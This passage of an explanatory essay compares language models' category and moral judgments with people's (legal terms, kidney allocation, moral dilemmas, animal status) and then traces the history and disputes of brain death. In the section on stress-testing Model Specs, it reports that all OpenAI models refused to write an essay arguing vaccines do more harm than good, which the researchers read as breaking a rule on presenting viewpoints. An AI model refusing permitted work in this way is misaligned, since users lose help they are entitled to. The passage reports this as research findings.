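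Parikh acknowledges that the comparison is rough. The people were American undergraduates in about 2004 who listed as many examples as they could, whereas the models gave one word per answer. Pooling eight answers per model also mixes variation within a model with variation between models. But the gap remained when Parikh gave each model a single vote in each of the 14 categories with full human data. The top answer received 75% of the models' votes, compared with 34% of people's.

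The census doesn't locate any category's boundary, since a model that always says "oak" may still accept a ginkgo as a tree. It does matter for boundary cases, because someone who asks a model for examples to test a rule against will mostly get typical members, which are the least likely to expose a problem. Someone who asks three different models about a hard case may also be getting close to one opinion rather than three independent ones.

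Smaller models can also list things that don't exist as members of a category. Pedrotti and colleagues asked Italian speakers and open models to list kinds of everyday things, such as kinds of dog or fir. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters did best, but about 18% of the expressions it produced never appeared in a large collection of Italian text. One was "white Scotch fir", which the model seems to have formed on the pattern of real tree names.

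### Disputed wording in law

American judges often ask how ordinary speakers would understand a disputed word, and some have begun to consult chatbots. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a case in which Judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to explore whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy.

In an early test based on Hart's rule about vehicles in the park, Engel and McAdams asked GPT-3.5 whether objects such as buses, bicycles and skateboards are vehicles (*Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, 2024). They ran each prompt 100 times and compared the spread of answers with legal scholar Kevin Tobia's survey of more than 2,800 people. According to *Judge AI* (2026), the model's answers matched people's reasonably well.

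Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *Prompting from the bench*, using 138 insurance disputes, each judged by about 30 people. In one, a driver's policy covers car accessories, and a minor accident damages the GPS device in the car. The researchers gave every dispute to 15 models in nine wordings. Some wordings only changed "yes or no" to "no or yes", while others asked whether the model disagreed with a statement.

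Models gave the same verdict under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute. This makes the models look worse than they were, because some wordings contained double negatives that confuse people too. GPT-4 was the most consistent, with at least seven of its nine verdicts agreeing in 125 of the 138 disputes. Still, a lawyer who can change a model's verdict by rephrasing the question has an incentive to do so.

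GPT-4 also came closest to people. With the wording that worked best for it, it predicted the majority's verdict in 83% of disputes, whereas always answering "covered" would have been right in 61%. The 83% is slightly inflated because the researchers used the human answers to choose the cut-off between a yes and a no. In one dispute, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint and the tub cracks, damaging her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of people agreed.

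These models are now well behind the leading ones. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that state-of-the-art models are less sensitive to wording than smaller models and correlate somewhat with human judgments, but still sometimes give implausible yes-or-no answers.

The best result for the models comes from *The ordinary meaning bot*, in which Kruse (2026) had GPT-4o simulate the 2,835 participants in Tobia's vehicle survey, using realistic demographic profiles. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions, found no significant difference between the simulated and real answers (p = 0.915). The test alone doesn't show that the simulation was right about each object. Tobia's list also includes easy cases such as the bus, which can improve the overall fit, while the insurance scenarios from Purushothama and colleagues were all modelled on disputes. Both results could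 be right, since a model may reproduce a well-known survey closely and still be unreliable on a new contested insurance policy.

### Images built to divide the models

In *Controversial stimuli* (2019), Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte proposed creating disputed cases by adjusting an image until two image classifiers confidently disagree about it. At least one classifier must be wrong, and showing the image to people indicates which classifier's category boundary is closer to the human one. But when both classifiers had been trained to resist small deceptive changes to images, this method often produced pictures in which people couldn't recognise anything.

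In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) avoided most of that problem by using an image generator that produces object-like pictures. They made 1,008 images, each of which two of four robust classifiers labelled differently, for example as "lion" and "garbage truck". Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten judging each image. The classifiers matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is close to chance. The majority choice of the other participants predicted the same choices at least 85% of the time.

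The experiment's design partly explains this result. The two targeted classifiers always gave opposite answers, so each person agreed with exactly one of them, and the average across the four classifiers had to be about 50%. But the design allowed one classifier to agree with people much more often than the others did, and none did so, even on images where all ten people agreed.

Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust classifiers that they had not used to make the images. These agreed with a given person 67.3% of the time on average, whereas two people agreed 81.3% of the time. This is better evidence of a general gap, because nobody had designed the images to fool those classifiers. Classifiers that were better at resisting deceptive changes did not agree with people more often. Robustness training teaches a classifier to keep its answer stable on images close to ordinary photographs,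 but doesn't directly teach it where one category should end and another begin.

### Contested cases

When people disagree, a model can't match all of them, but it could still represent how divided they are. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, found evidence that models represent this division. They recorded a model's internal activity as it processed pairs of sentences that differed in plausibility, such as one describing a probable event and one describing an impossible event. They averaged the differences in activity across pairs to get a direction that separates the two kinds of sentence. They then used new sentences' positions along three such directions to predict how people would classify them. For one set of scenarios, people had said whether each event was possible. The predictions below come from Gemma 2, a small Google model with 9 billion parameters.

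| Someone is about to stay awake for... | People who called it possible | Predicted from the model's internal directions | Predicted from the sentence's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The prediction from the model's internal activity places five days, a case on which people are divided, between the other two. The probability the model assigns to the sentence barely differs across the three cases. Across several datasets, the internal directions were also better than the alternatives at predicting which sentences people would disagree about. This supports the view that models learn graded human categories, including the in-between cases.

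However, Lepori and colleagues had to fit a statistical model to people's answers to extract this information, and a model may not use it well in its own judgments. In an extreme example, Mishra and colleagues' small models often reasoned their way to the right answer and then chose option A. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) examined how models labeled the emotions in pieces of text. For gratitude, models' judgments correlated with people's at 0.59 to 0.76. But models' uncertainty about a text correlated with people's disagreement about it at only 0.20 to 0.24.

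Overall accuracy can hide all of this, because contested cases are usually rare. Philippov and colleagues' 307 hard items are about 6% of their test. A model that got every one of them wrong and everything else right would still score 93.7%, less than two points behind GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 actually got about a third of them wrong, which was roughly half of all its errors. (Some of that concentration is due to how the researchers selected the items.)

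For contested cases, it is fairer to judge models against how well people agree with one another. By that standard, the leading language models are only slightly behind expert lexicographers on fine word senses, while the 17 image classifiers are 14 percentage points behind ordinary people on images made to be divisive. Both comparisons weight every item equally, whether or not the answer matters.

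## Do models part from people where a case is morally contested?

Mismatches between models and people are more likely to matter in moral verdicts than in classifying birds or fruit, because moral verdicts often affect what someone does next. People also disagree about many moral cases, so researchers can check whether models' verdicts stay close to people's as a case becomes more disputed.

### Dilemmas from an advice forum

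*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The dilemmas come with 51,776 human judgments of "acceptable" or "unacceptable", an average of 32 each. Much of the forum was probably in the models' training data, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword the posts and kept only the 7.2% that it never identified as coming from the forum. They then asked each model for as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had given.

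The researchers measured the gap between the share of people who called the behaviour acceptable and the share of a model's answers that did. The average gap was about 0.25 for GPT models and 0.28 for Claude models, and it was smallest, at 0.22, for a panel that mixed answers from all the models. Telling a model to answer as someone of a particular age and gender didn't narrow it. The gap was small where at least 90% of people agreed, but where people split about evenly, it was about 0.3 for the panel and 0.34 for the GPT models.

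Part of this pattern comes from how the difference is calculated. A model that always gives the more popular verdict differs from people by 0.05 when 95% of them call an act acceptable. When people are evenly split, either verdict differs from them by 0.50. Chance also matters more in divided cases, since two groups of 32 people from the same evenly divided population would differ by about 0.10 on average.

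| How people split | Gap if a model always gives the more popular verdict | Gap if it always gives the less popular one | Average gap between two random groups of 32 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 5% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 80% to 20% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 70% to 30% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| 50% to 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

When people split evenly, a gap of 0.3 means the panel's answers divided roughly 80 to 20 one way or the other. The panel was less one-sided than a model with a single answer would be, but much more one-sided than a second group of people would be. The gap doesn't show that the panel judged these cases badly, because there was no human majority for it to contradict.

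A model that repeatedly sides with the minority where people have a clear majority would be better evidence of a real difference in judgment. So would a model that leans the same way across many evenly divided cases, if the lean persists when the wording changes. Russo and colleagues report such a lean. In the most divided dilemmas, even the best models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable". If they had picked sides arbitrarily, they would have chosen "unacceptable" about as often.

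The models' explanations also drew on fewer values. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of all mentions in the models' explanations and 35.2% in people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Some difference is expected, since thousands of strangers will give more varied reasons than ten models asked repeatedly. This narrow range also seems to be partly a default that prompting can change. When Russo and colleagues told models to reason from a sample of the values people usually raise on a topic, alignment improved by 64.3%.

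### Choosing who gets a kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) found stronger evidence of a difference in judgment. They asked nine models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The scenarios came from earlier experiments with people and described each patient by a few facts, such as age, drinks per day and number of dependents.

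When one patient had the advantage on every count, more than 90% of people typically chose that patient, and so did the models. In several of the contested scenarios, which earlier researchers had designed to divide people, most models favoured the patient whom the human majority had passed over. A model that always gives one answer could just as easily have sided with the majority, so that consistency alone doesn't explain the result. The models put more weight on the years of life a patient would gain and the hours they could work afterwards, while people cared more about time on the waiting list and obesity.

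Another experiment used eight patient profiles, which combined age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (no other major problems or skin cancer in remission). The researchers compared the choices of 289 people with those of the models on all 28 pairings. Every model agreed with people about the two strongest and two weakest candidates, but many disagreed with people about the other four. People generally put youth ahead of light drinking, while many models did the reverse. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whereas people could prefer an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission.

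Some of the models' choices were too unstable to count as a moral view different from people's. When Dickerson and colleagues swapped the order of the two descriptions, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its choice of patient in five of 14 scenarios, while Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. Across models, almost all the changes came in scenarios where the patients had different numbers of dependents. Some models may have had no stable preference about dependents.

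### Hesitation and chance

People sometimes hesitate over which patient should get a kidney, so Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin. People chose it in nearly all the scenarios, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models, though still much less than people. Replacing the coin flip with "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference.

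The models were also more uniform when they had to choose a patient. People went against their group's majority in 17.31% of choices, whereas a model departed from its own usual answer in only 0.24% to 6.19%. Dickerson and colleagues don't treat repeated answers from one model as a population, but they argue that a hospital that consulted a single model repeatedly would get that model's spread of answers, with little sign that people disagree.

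They then tried *fine-tuning*, or training an existing model further on a small set of examples. In an earlier study, 132 people had each made 40 kidney decisions. They trained four open models on 30 decisions from each person, 3,960 in all, and tested them on the remaining ten. Accuracy rose from 54–58% to 69–77% when the only options were the two patients, and from 41–46% to 56–66% when a coin flip was also allowed. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen-3 with 14 billion parameters, did about as well as a simple decision tree fitted to the same data.

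Fine-tuning taught the models to flip a coin in some cases instead of choosing a patient, but usually in the wrong cases. In more than 60% of the decisions where the models flipped a coin, the person had chosen a patient. The models also chose a patient in more than 75% of the decisions where the person had flipped a coin. Some of these errors may be unavoidable, because three facts about each patient may not be enough to predict when a particular person will hesitate. Even so, a hospital could not rely on these models to flag difficult cases.

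In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, three of the same researchers (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) later found a case where models leave the decision to chance far more often than people do. They tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. Two patients need a kidney, and only one has a history of heavy drinking, drug use or smoking. In the human data, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the patient without that history. Models did so in 9.4% of answers with reasoning and 24.7% without it, and mostly chose to decide at random instead.

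In a related set of scenarios, models and people held such patients about equally responsible for their behaviour, averaging 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale. But models rated it more unfair to allocate the kidney on that basis, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with people's 3.9. Most models that rated a patient highly responsible and still left the allocation to chance acknowledged the responsibility in their written reasoning, then set it aside for the sake of fairness or equal treatment.

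Choosing at random was therefore a moral verdict here, whereas a coin flip in the earlier study was meant to express indecision. Hosseini and colleagues tried "flip a coin" and other wordings, and the models still preferred a random choice. The researchers attribute the contrast with the earlier study to the scenario, in which the patients were otherwise identical and the behaviour did not affect the medical outlook.

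### The same verdict for different reasons

Models can also match people's verdicts while giving different reasons for them. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) selected 500 short moral questions from the ETHICS benchmark and collected new verdicts from people and models. For three of the five types of question, they also compared the reasons each judge selected from a fixed list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority of three human judges on 88% to 89% of the questions. The human judges agreed with one another 88.1% of the time.

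The reasons differed most in questions about excuses. In one, someone asks whether a driver is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth, and the driver says no, because he stole the car. Every judge rejected the excuse. Two of the three people classed it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, but all the models classed it as morally wrong. Across the excuse questions, people most often classed the excuse as "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the leading models most often classed it as "morally wrong" (57.0%).

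People's reasons varied a good deal too. For everyday wrongs, judges could select several moral principles, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises. The overlap between two judges is the number of principles both selected divided by the number either selected. It averaged 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model, so models differed from people only somewhat more than people differed from one another. The leading models were more alike, with an overlap of 0.69. Machidon and colleagues caution that a stated reason may not be what produced the verdict.

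If judges do decide by the reasons they state, those who agree on easy cases for different reasons should disagree on some hard ones, as the two park keepers did over the electric car. This is likely in contested cases, because the plausible reasons often conflict. A judge who rejects irrelevant excuses and one who rejects excuses that involve wrongdoing would both reject the car thief's excuse. They would disagree about an irrelevant excuse that involves no wrongdoing, or a relevant one that does, such as that of a driver who can't pay the toll because the police have just arrested him for theft.

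One question in the benchmark fits this description. Someone who is due to walk the dog says they won't, because they walked it yesterday. That excuse is irrelevant but hardly immoral, so a judge who cared only about wrongdoing should accept it. Nearly all the models rejected it, and several classed it as morally wrong. Those models may have applied "morally wrong" loosely to any bad excuse, in which case their reasons differed less from people's than the labels suggest.

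Machidon and colleagues warn that models may generalise differently from people if they judge on different grounds, but they did not test this. A test would record judges' reasons on easy cases and then use them to predict who will disagree on new ones. The two kidney studies come closest. In the first, people and models generally both favoured the lighter drinker when the patients differed only in drinking. People may have been holding drinkers responsible for their illness, while the models were estimating who would benefit more. The second study removed the medical difference but kept the difference in responsibility. Most people still favoured the patient without the harmful habit, but most models no longer did.

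Another result weakly supports this explanation. In a version about hip replacement, where smoking complicates recovery from surgery, models favoured the non-smoker in 23% of answers, compared with 16% for kidneys and 12% for lung cancer. But the difference was not statistically significant, and a few models accounted for most of it. The two kidney studies also used different models, and nobody made the prediction in advance. The explanation fits the results but still needs a direct test.

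### Gaps in written rules

Developers can try to settle contested cases in advance by writing down how a model should behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for places where such a document gives conflicting or insufficient guidance. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, sampled 150,000 pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had models write requests that forced a choice between the two values. In one request, a user wants a paragraph with no caveats assuring a company's board that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs.

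Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Claude 4 Opus scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the researchers used the spread of scores to measure disagreement. More than 70,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

Disagreement between the OpenAI models was a useful sign of problems in the Model Spec. Three models judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. By majority vote, they flagged all five answers as non-compliant or ambiguous in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, and in 5.1% of scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. If five quite different answers all seem to break the rules, the rules may not allow any acceptable answer.

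Zhang and colleagues found that rules in the Model Spec can conflict. Under the Model Spec, models should assume that users have good intentions but also avoid giving out dangerous information, and for some research requests, both helping and refusing broke one of these rules. The Model Spec also sometimes failed to distinguish good answers from poor ones. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items. Only some suggested safer alternatives, but the judges rated all the answers equally compliant.

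The three judges also often disagreed with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of κ for more than two judges, was 0.42. One dispute was over what counts as "factual". A parent had asked for a home science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and an OpenAI model wrote one. OpenAI's o3 judged it compliant because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that deliberately omitting established theories broke the requirement of factual accuracy. This is a penumbral case in Hart's sense, and a rule-writer could now add a sentence to cover it.

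This method can find gaps without asking people to judge thousands of cases, but because it compares models only with other models, it can miss a problem they all share. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which Zhang and colleagues read as breaking the document's rule about presenting any point of view. Philippov and colleagues found that models agree with one another more than with people, which suggests that such shared problems could be common.

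### Who counts

Everyone accepts that the people in these kidney scenarios have moral status, meaning that their interests count. Tests of who or what has that status are much rarer. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, compared how seven models and people value animals. In one set of dilemmas, two individuals are dying of the same disease and there is medicine for only one. Each was described as having high or low cognitive capacity, and both as equally able to suffer.

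The 296 people in the human data favoured a human over a chimpanzee in every pairing. When the two had equal cognitive capacities, all seven models chose the midpoint of the scale, which meant no preference. When the chimpanzee had the higher capacity, five models favoured the chimpanzee and the other two chose the midpoint.

People and models could still agree in ordinary cases, because humans usually have greater cognitive capacities than other animals. In another task, adults and models chose between rescuing a boat carrying humans and one carrying dogs or pigs, with no mention of capacities. The models nearly always chose to save one human over as many as 100 animals, and favoured humans even more strongly than the adults did. Both sets of results would make sense if the models' choices depended on capacity rather than species.

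Jotautaitė and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively. Mentioning cognitive capacity may have led the models to give it more weight, and the questionnaires may have been in their training data. All seven models are also older than the current leading ones. If the explanation is right, it matters for people as well as chimpanzees. When both patients were human, nearly all the models consistently favoured the one with higher cognitive capacity, while people had only a weak preference. A hospital that followed the models' rule would put patients with severe cognitive impairments at a disadvantage.

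A model's views about minds may also depend on how its developers trained it to describe itself. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports that changing models' internal activity so that they claimed to be conscious made their answers to a social survey more like people's. This intervention also changed the models' beliefs about what animals are capable of.

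Searches found no studies that compare models with people on brain death, embryos, uploaded minds or the moral status of AI systems. Researchers have used a broader questionnaire, the PhilPapers Survey, which records the positions of 1,785 philosophers on subjects including ethics and the philosophy of mind. The philosopher David Freeborn gave the 2020 edition to several models, according to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*. Shi and Haupt ask whether models preserve the philosophers' disagreements or turn them into an artificial consensus. A model that agreed with philosophers might still disagree with the patients, relatives and doctors affected by decisions in contested cases.

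A direct test on brain death could use the same design as the chimpanzee dilemmas. Researchers could describe to people and models patients whose heartbeat, breathing and brain function vary independently, then ask whether each patient is alive and whether surgeons may remove the organs. Asking both questions would show whether a disagreement was about the category "alive" or about what doctors may do to a living patient.

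## Why did brain death split a category that had seemed settled?

Since the 1950s, ventilators have kept some patients' hearts beating after their brains have permanently stopped working, and doctors, judges and families have argued about whether these patients are alive. This is the best documented case of a technology separating features that had always occurred together.

Doctors used to recognise death when a person had no response, breath or pulse for some minutes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death*, this test relied on the brain, heart and lungs failing together. Severe enough brain damage soon stopped the breathing and then the heart, and a stopped heart soon destroyed the brain, so nobody had to decide which sign mattered most.

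### How ventilators parted heartbeat from brain function

The heart can beat for a time without signals from the brain, but it needs oxygen. Normally the brainstem, the lower part of the brain, drives the breathing that supplies that oxygen. A mechanical ventilator can move air in and out of the lungs even when the brainstem has stopped working, so the heart can keep beating after the whole brain has stopped.

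A brain-dead patient has a pulse and looks asleep. People often confuse brain death with the vegetative state, which no country's law counts as death. Vegetative patients have lost awareness, but their brainstem still works, so they breathe unaided, have cycles of sleep and waking, and may cough or gag.

American courts at first treated the definition of death as settled. In 1957 a car accident in Arkansas killed Hugh Smith and left his wife, Lucy, in a coma until she died 17 days later. A petitioner argued that modern medical science showed the couple had died at the same moment, because both had lost the power to will at once. The state's supreme court dismissed the petition and refused to consider the medical evidence. It held that "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead", and treated this as too well established to need proof.

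### What the Harvard committee proposed

The Smith case appears in *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), the report of a Harvard Medical School committee led by Henry Beecher. The committee wanted doctors to adopt a new criterion for death. A patient would meet it by showing no response even to intense pain, no reflexes, no movement, and no effort to breathe during three minutes off the ventilator. A flat electroencephalogram, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, would confirm the finding. Doctors had to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later and rule out low body temperature and sedative drugs.

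The committee gave two reasons for the change. Permanently comatose patients were a great burden on their families, on hospitals and on other people who needed the beds. The old criteria could also "lead to controversy in obtaining organs for transplantation". Scholars still dispute how much the second reason mattered. Wijdicks concluded from historical documents that transplantation was not the main motive, whereas *Brain-Dead Patients are not Cadavers* describes the new definition as serving the goal of increasing the organ supply. The committee advised that doctors who declared a patient dead should take no part in a later transplant.

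The committee said doctors should declare death before turning off the ventilator, because otherwise they would be turning it off on someone the law still counted as alive. Clinton (2025) points out in *Defining Death Anew* that American medicine had no accepted way to withdraw life support from a living comatose patient until a court case in 1976. Reclassifying the patient as dead allowed doctors to turn off the ventilator without one.

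The report says much less about why a patient in this condition is dead. It states that an organ with no possibility of working again is dead for all practical purposes. That may show that the brain is dead, but the dispute is about whether the patient is. The committee didn't think earlier doctors had been mistaken, because a missing heartbeat was a "sufficiently accurate" sign of death when the brain always died within minutes of the heart stopping.

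### Two criteria in one Act

Surgeons were already facing the question. For the first human heart transplant, in South Africa in December 1967, Christiaan Barnard's team took the donor off the ventilator and waited until the heart had shown no activity for five minutes, according to *Reperfusion Strategies in Donation After Circulatory Death Heart Transplantation*. In May 1968 surgeons in Virginia removed the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man with a severe brain haemorrhage, about twenty hours after he reached the hospital. His family, who had not consented, sued for wrongful death. The doctors won in 1972 on the grounds that the state of Tucker's brain meant he was already dead. Clinton describes this as the first time an American court accepted loss of brain function as a legal definition of death.

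In 1970, Kansas passed the first statute to recognise brain death, at the request of a university transplant programme. The statute gave two definitions of death and mentioned transplantation, so critics worried that organ donors could be declared dead by a different standard from everyone else. Other states wrote their own versions, and by 1980 the wording varied a good deal.

The Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law published in 1980 for states to adopt, was meant to end this. Under the Act, a person is dead who has sustained either of the following:

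- "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions"
- "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem"

The Act is now law in 37 states, and the rest have similar rules. Its drafters chose not to explain how the two criteria relate, because they thought taking a philosophical position would lose them support. The neurologist James Bernat and two colleagues objected that a standard of death "must be adequate in all cases, not merely the overwhelming number". They proposed a law under which all death is brain death, and a stopped heart is the usual evidence of it.

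### Is a brain-dead body still a living organism?

The best-known justification for the brain criterion is that death is the loss of the *integrated functioning* of the organism as a whole. Hair, skin and bone can outlast a person, so death can't require every part to stop. On this account, an organism dies when its parts no longer work together, and the brain coordinates them by controlling breathing, blood pressure, temperature and hormones.

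People who count brain death as death often compare it to decapitation, because a brain that gets no blood is much like a missing one. If surgeons could keep blood flowing through a headless body, few people would say the person was still alive.

The neurologist Alan Shewmon challenged this account with evidence from patients who met the tests for brain death but stayed on ventilators. Their bodies absorbed nutrients, healed wounds, fought infections and kept their internal conditions stable. A few went through puberty, grew, or carried a pregnancy, and one body survived for more than twenty years. Shewmon concluded that the brain improves the body's integration but doesn't create it.

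Some defenders reply that these processes are not the relevant kind of integration, because organs can keep working side by side without forming one organism. Others say that an organism has to integrate itself, and that beyond some degree of dependence on machines it no longer does. They then have to explain why a conscious patient who depends on a ventilator is plainly alive. They answer that self-integration comes in degrees and that brain-dead patients fall below the threshold, but this requires them to explain where the threshold is and why.

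Shewmon's evidence seems to rule out the simplest version of the integration account, in which the body stops working as a whole without the brain. Long survival is rare, but hospitals usually stop treatment within days of the diagnosis, so its rarity is weak evidence of how long these bodies could survive if treatment continued.

### Accounts based on vital work or consciousness

In 2008 the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US government, defended the brain criterion without relying on integration. It argued that a living organism performs a "fundamental vital work": it is receptive to its surroundings, acts on them to get what it needs, and feels a need that drives it to do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Council took both consciousness and the drive to breathe as signs of this work. Brain-dead patients have neither, but a vegetative patient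 still breathes unaided and so is alive by this standard.

Critics call the Council's account ad hoc. Shewmon argues that an organism needs integration to exist at all, before it can do any work to stay alive. Defenders reply that biologists have good independent reasons to care how organisms interact with their environment.

On another account, death is the end of the person, which comes when the capacity for consciousness is permanently lost. The philosopher Robert Veatch defended a version of this view in the 1970s, and many philosophers and bioethicists support it. On this view, a permanently vegetative patient is dead even while still breathing. The philosopher Richard Roelofs objected that nobody doubts a frog survives the removal of much of its brain, and he saw no clear reason to treat humans differently. A practical objection is that doctors have no validated test for the permanent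 loss of consciousness alone.

| What ends at death | Brain-dead patient on a ventilator | Permanently unconscious patient who breathes unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Integration of the body by the brain | Dead | Alive |
| Integration of the body, with or without the brain | Alive | Alive |
| The organism's vital work | Dead | Alive |
| The capacity for consciousness | Dead | Dead |

Three of these accounts agree about the brain-dead patient for different reasons, and doctors' reasons also differ. *A survey of American neurologists about brain death* found that almost half accepted brain death as death because the patient is permanently unconscious. That reason, applied consistently, would also classify some vegetative patients as dead. More than half did not consider brain death equivalent to circulatory death. The sample was small and the response rate modest, but earlier surveys of other specialists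 gave very similar results.

### Jahi McMath

In December 2013, Jahi McMath, a 13-year-old girl, bled heavily after throat surgery in Oakland, California, and her heart stopped. Doctors restarted it, but lack of oxygen had badly injured her brain, and on December 12 they declared her brain-dead. *Re A (A Child) and the United Kingdom Code of Practice* recounts that her Christian parents believed death comes when the heart stops, and asked a court to keep her on the ventilator. A specialist from another hospital confirmed the diagnosis, and the judge ruled that she was dead under California law.

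A coroner issued a death certificate for McMath, and in January 2014 her mother moved her to New Jersey, where doctors treated her as a living patient in a coma. She went through puberty and, according to her family's lawyer, died on June 22, 2018. Her second death certificate came four and a half years after the first. KQED reported that a hospital doctor gave the preliminary cause of death as bleeding due to liver failure.

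Shewmon, who examined her in those years, thinks she was never brain-dead. In *The Extraordinary Case of Jahi McMath* (2021), he and Salamon write that she came to respond intermittently to commands, and they cite eyewitnesses and home videos. They accept that her doctors followed the guidelines, but they think the diagnosis, four electroencephalograms and a blood-flow test were all false positives. According to *When does life end?*, Shewmon thinks some blood still reached her brain, too little for the test to detect but enough for some recovery. The article also notes that nobody has proved beyond doubt that consciousness has ever returned after a diagnosis of brain death. Videos and eyewitness reports are weaker evidence than a repeat of the formal tests would have been.

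If Shewmon is right, the tests can give the wrong result even when doctors perform them properly, which would matter to every account in the table. But the family's dispute with the hospital did not depend on the tests. McMath's parents would have thought her alive even if every result had been correct, because her heart was beating.

### When legal death depends on the state

McMath's mother chose New Jersey because of a law passed in 1991. *Death not declared in violation of individual's religious beliefs* (2023), a section of the New Jersey Revised Statutes, bars doctors from declaring death on neurological grounds if there is reason to believe that this would violate the patient's religious beliefs. Doctors must then use only the heart-and-lung criterion. The evidence of the patient's beliefs can come from medical records, a relative or anyone else who knows them.

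In *Frequency of use of the religious exemption in New Jersey cases*, Son and Setta (2018) list most forms of Haredi (ultra-Orthodox) Judaism and many varieties of Buddhism among the traditions that strongly disagree with the brain criterion. They add that New Jersey also provides for health insurance to continue. New York and California require hospitals to make "reasonable accommodation" for families who object, but not to continue treatment indefinitely. Japan uses the heart-and-lung criterion by default and lets people opt in to the brain criterion so they can donate organs.

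Two patients with identical injuries can therefore differ in legal status because they are in different U.S. states or, within New Jersey, because of their religion.

### How the public classifies brain-dead patients

Most Americans surveyed say that a brain-dead patient is dead, but a large minority disagree or misunderstand the condition. Siminoff, Burant and Youngner (2004) asked Ohio residents about three patients. According to the US government summary *Many people still misunderstand "brain death" and its relation to organ donation*, 86% classified the brain-dead patient as dead, 57% said the same of a patient in a coma, and 34% said so of one in a vegetative state. Only the brain-dead patient is legally dead. In addition, 28% believed that brain-dead patients can still hear.

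Misunderstanding explains only some of the disagreement. Ludka, Hurse and Brummett (2025), in *An Investigation into the Public’s Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death*, showed 1,386 Americans a two-minute video about brain death and then described a patient whose family rejected the diagnosis. Participants answered 88% of the factual questions correctly on average, and 81.1% recognised that the patient was dead under US law. Yet 41.9% agreed that the hospital should have to continue treatment if the family wanted it. Fewer would want it for themselves (24.4%) or for a family member (27.3%), so many who agreed were probably deferring to other people's beliefs.

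The 81.1% measures knowledge of the law, and people can know the law and still reject it. A Canadian survey cited by Ludka and colleagues asked people for their own view, without a video, and 67.2% said the patient was dead. Some experts also disagreed. When researchers described a brain-dead patient kept on support for eight months because the family objected, 16% of US neurologists said the patient had not been dead during that time.

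The surveys also show that whether people classify a patient as dead doesn't reliably determine what they would allow doctors to do. In Ohio, 34% of respondents were willing to donate the organs of at least one patient they had classified as alive. In Ludka and colleagues' survey, 34.1% of the participants who recognised that the patient was legally dead would still require the hospital to continue treatment if the family asked. In another survey, described in *A scoping review of the perceptions of death*, 71% of 1,096 Americans thought it should be legal for an irreversibly comatose patient to donate organs, even though the question said that donation would cause the patient's death.

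### The law and medical practice since 2020

The Uniform Law Commission, which published the 1980 Act, began revising it in 2020. Some proposals would have brought the law closer to medical practice. Another would have let patients everywhere opt out of the brain criterion for religious or philosophical reasons. The Catholic Medical Association supported an opt-out, while the American Society of Transplant Surgeons and several state hospital associations opposed it. The Commission paused the work in 2023 without agreement, and Clinton, writing in December 2025, describes the pause as indefinite.

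Also in 2023, the American Academy of Neurology published a consensus guideline that tells doctors to check that there is "no evidence of function of the brain as a whole" and that this state is *permanent*. The Act instead refers to the *irreversible* loss of "all functions of the entire brain".

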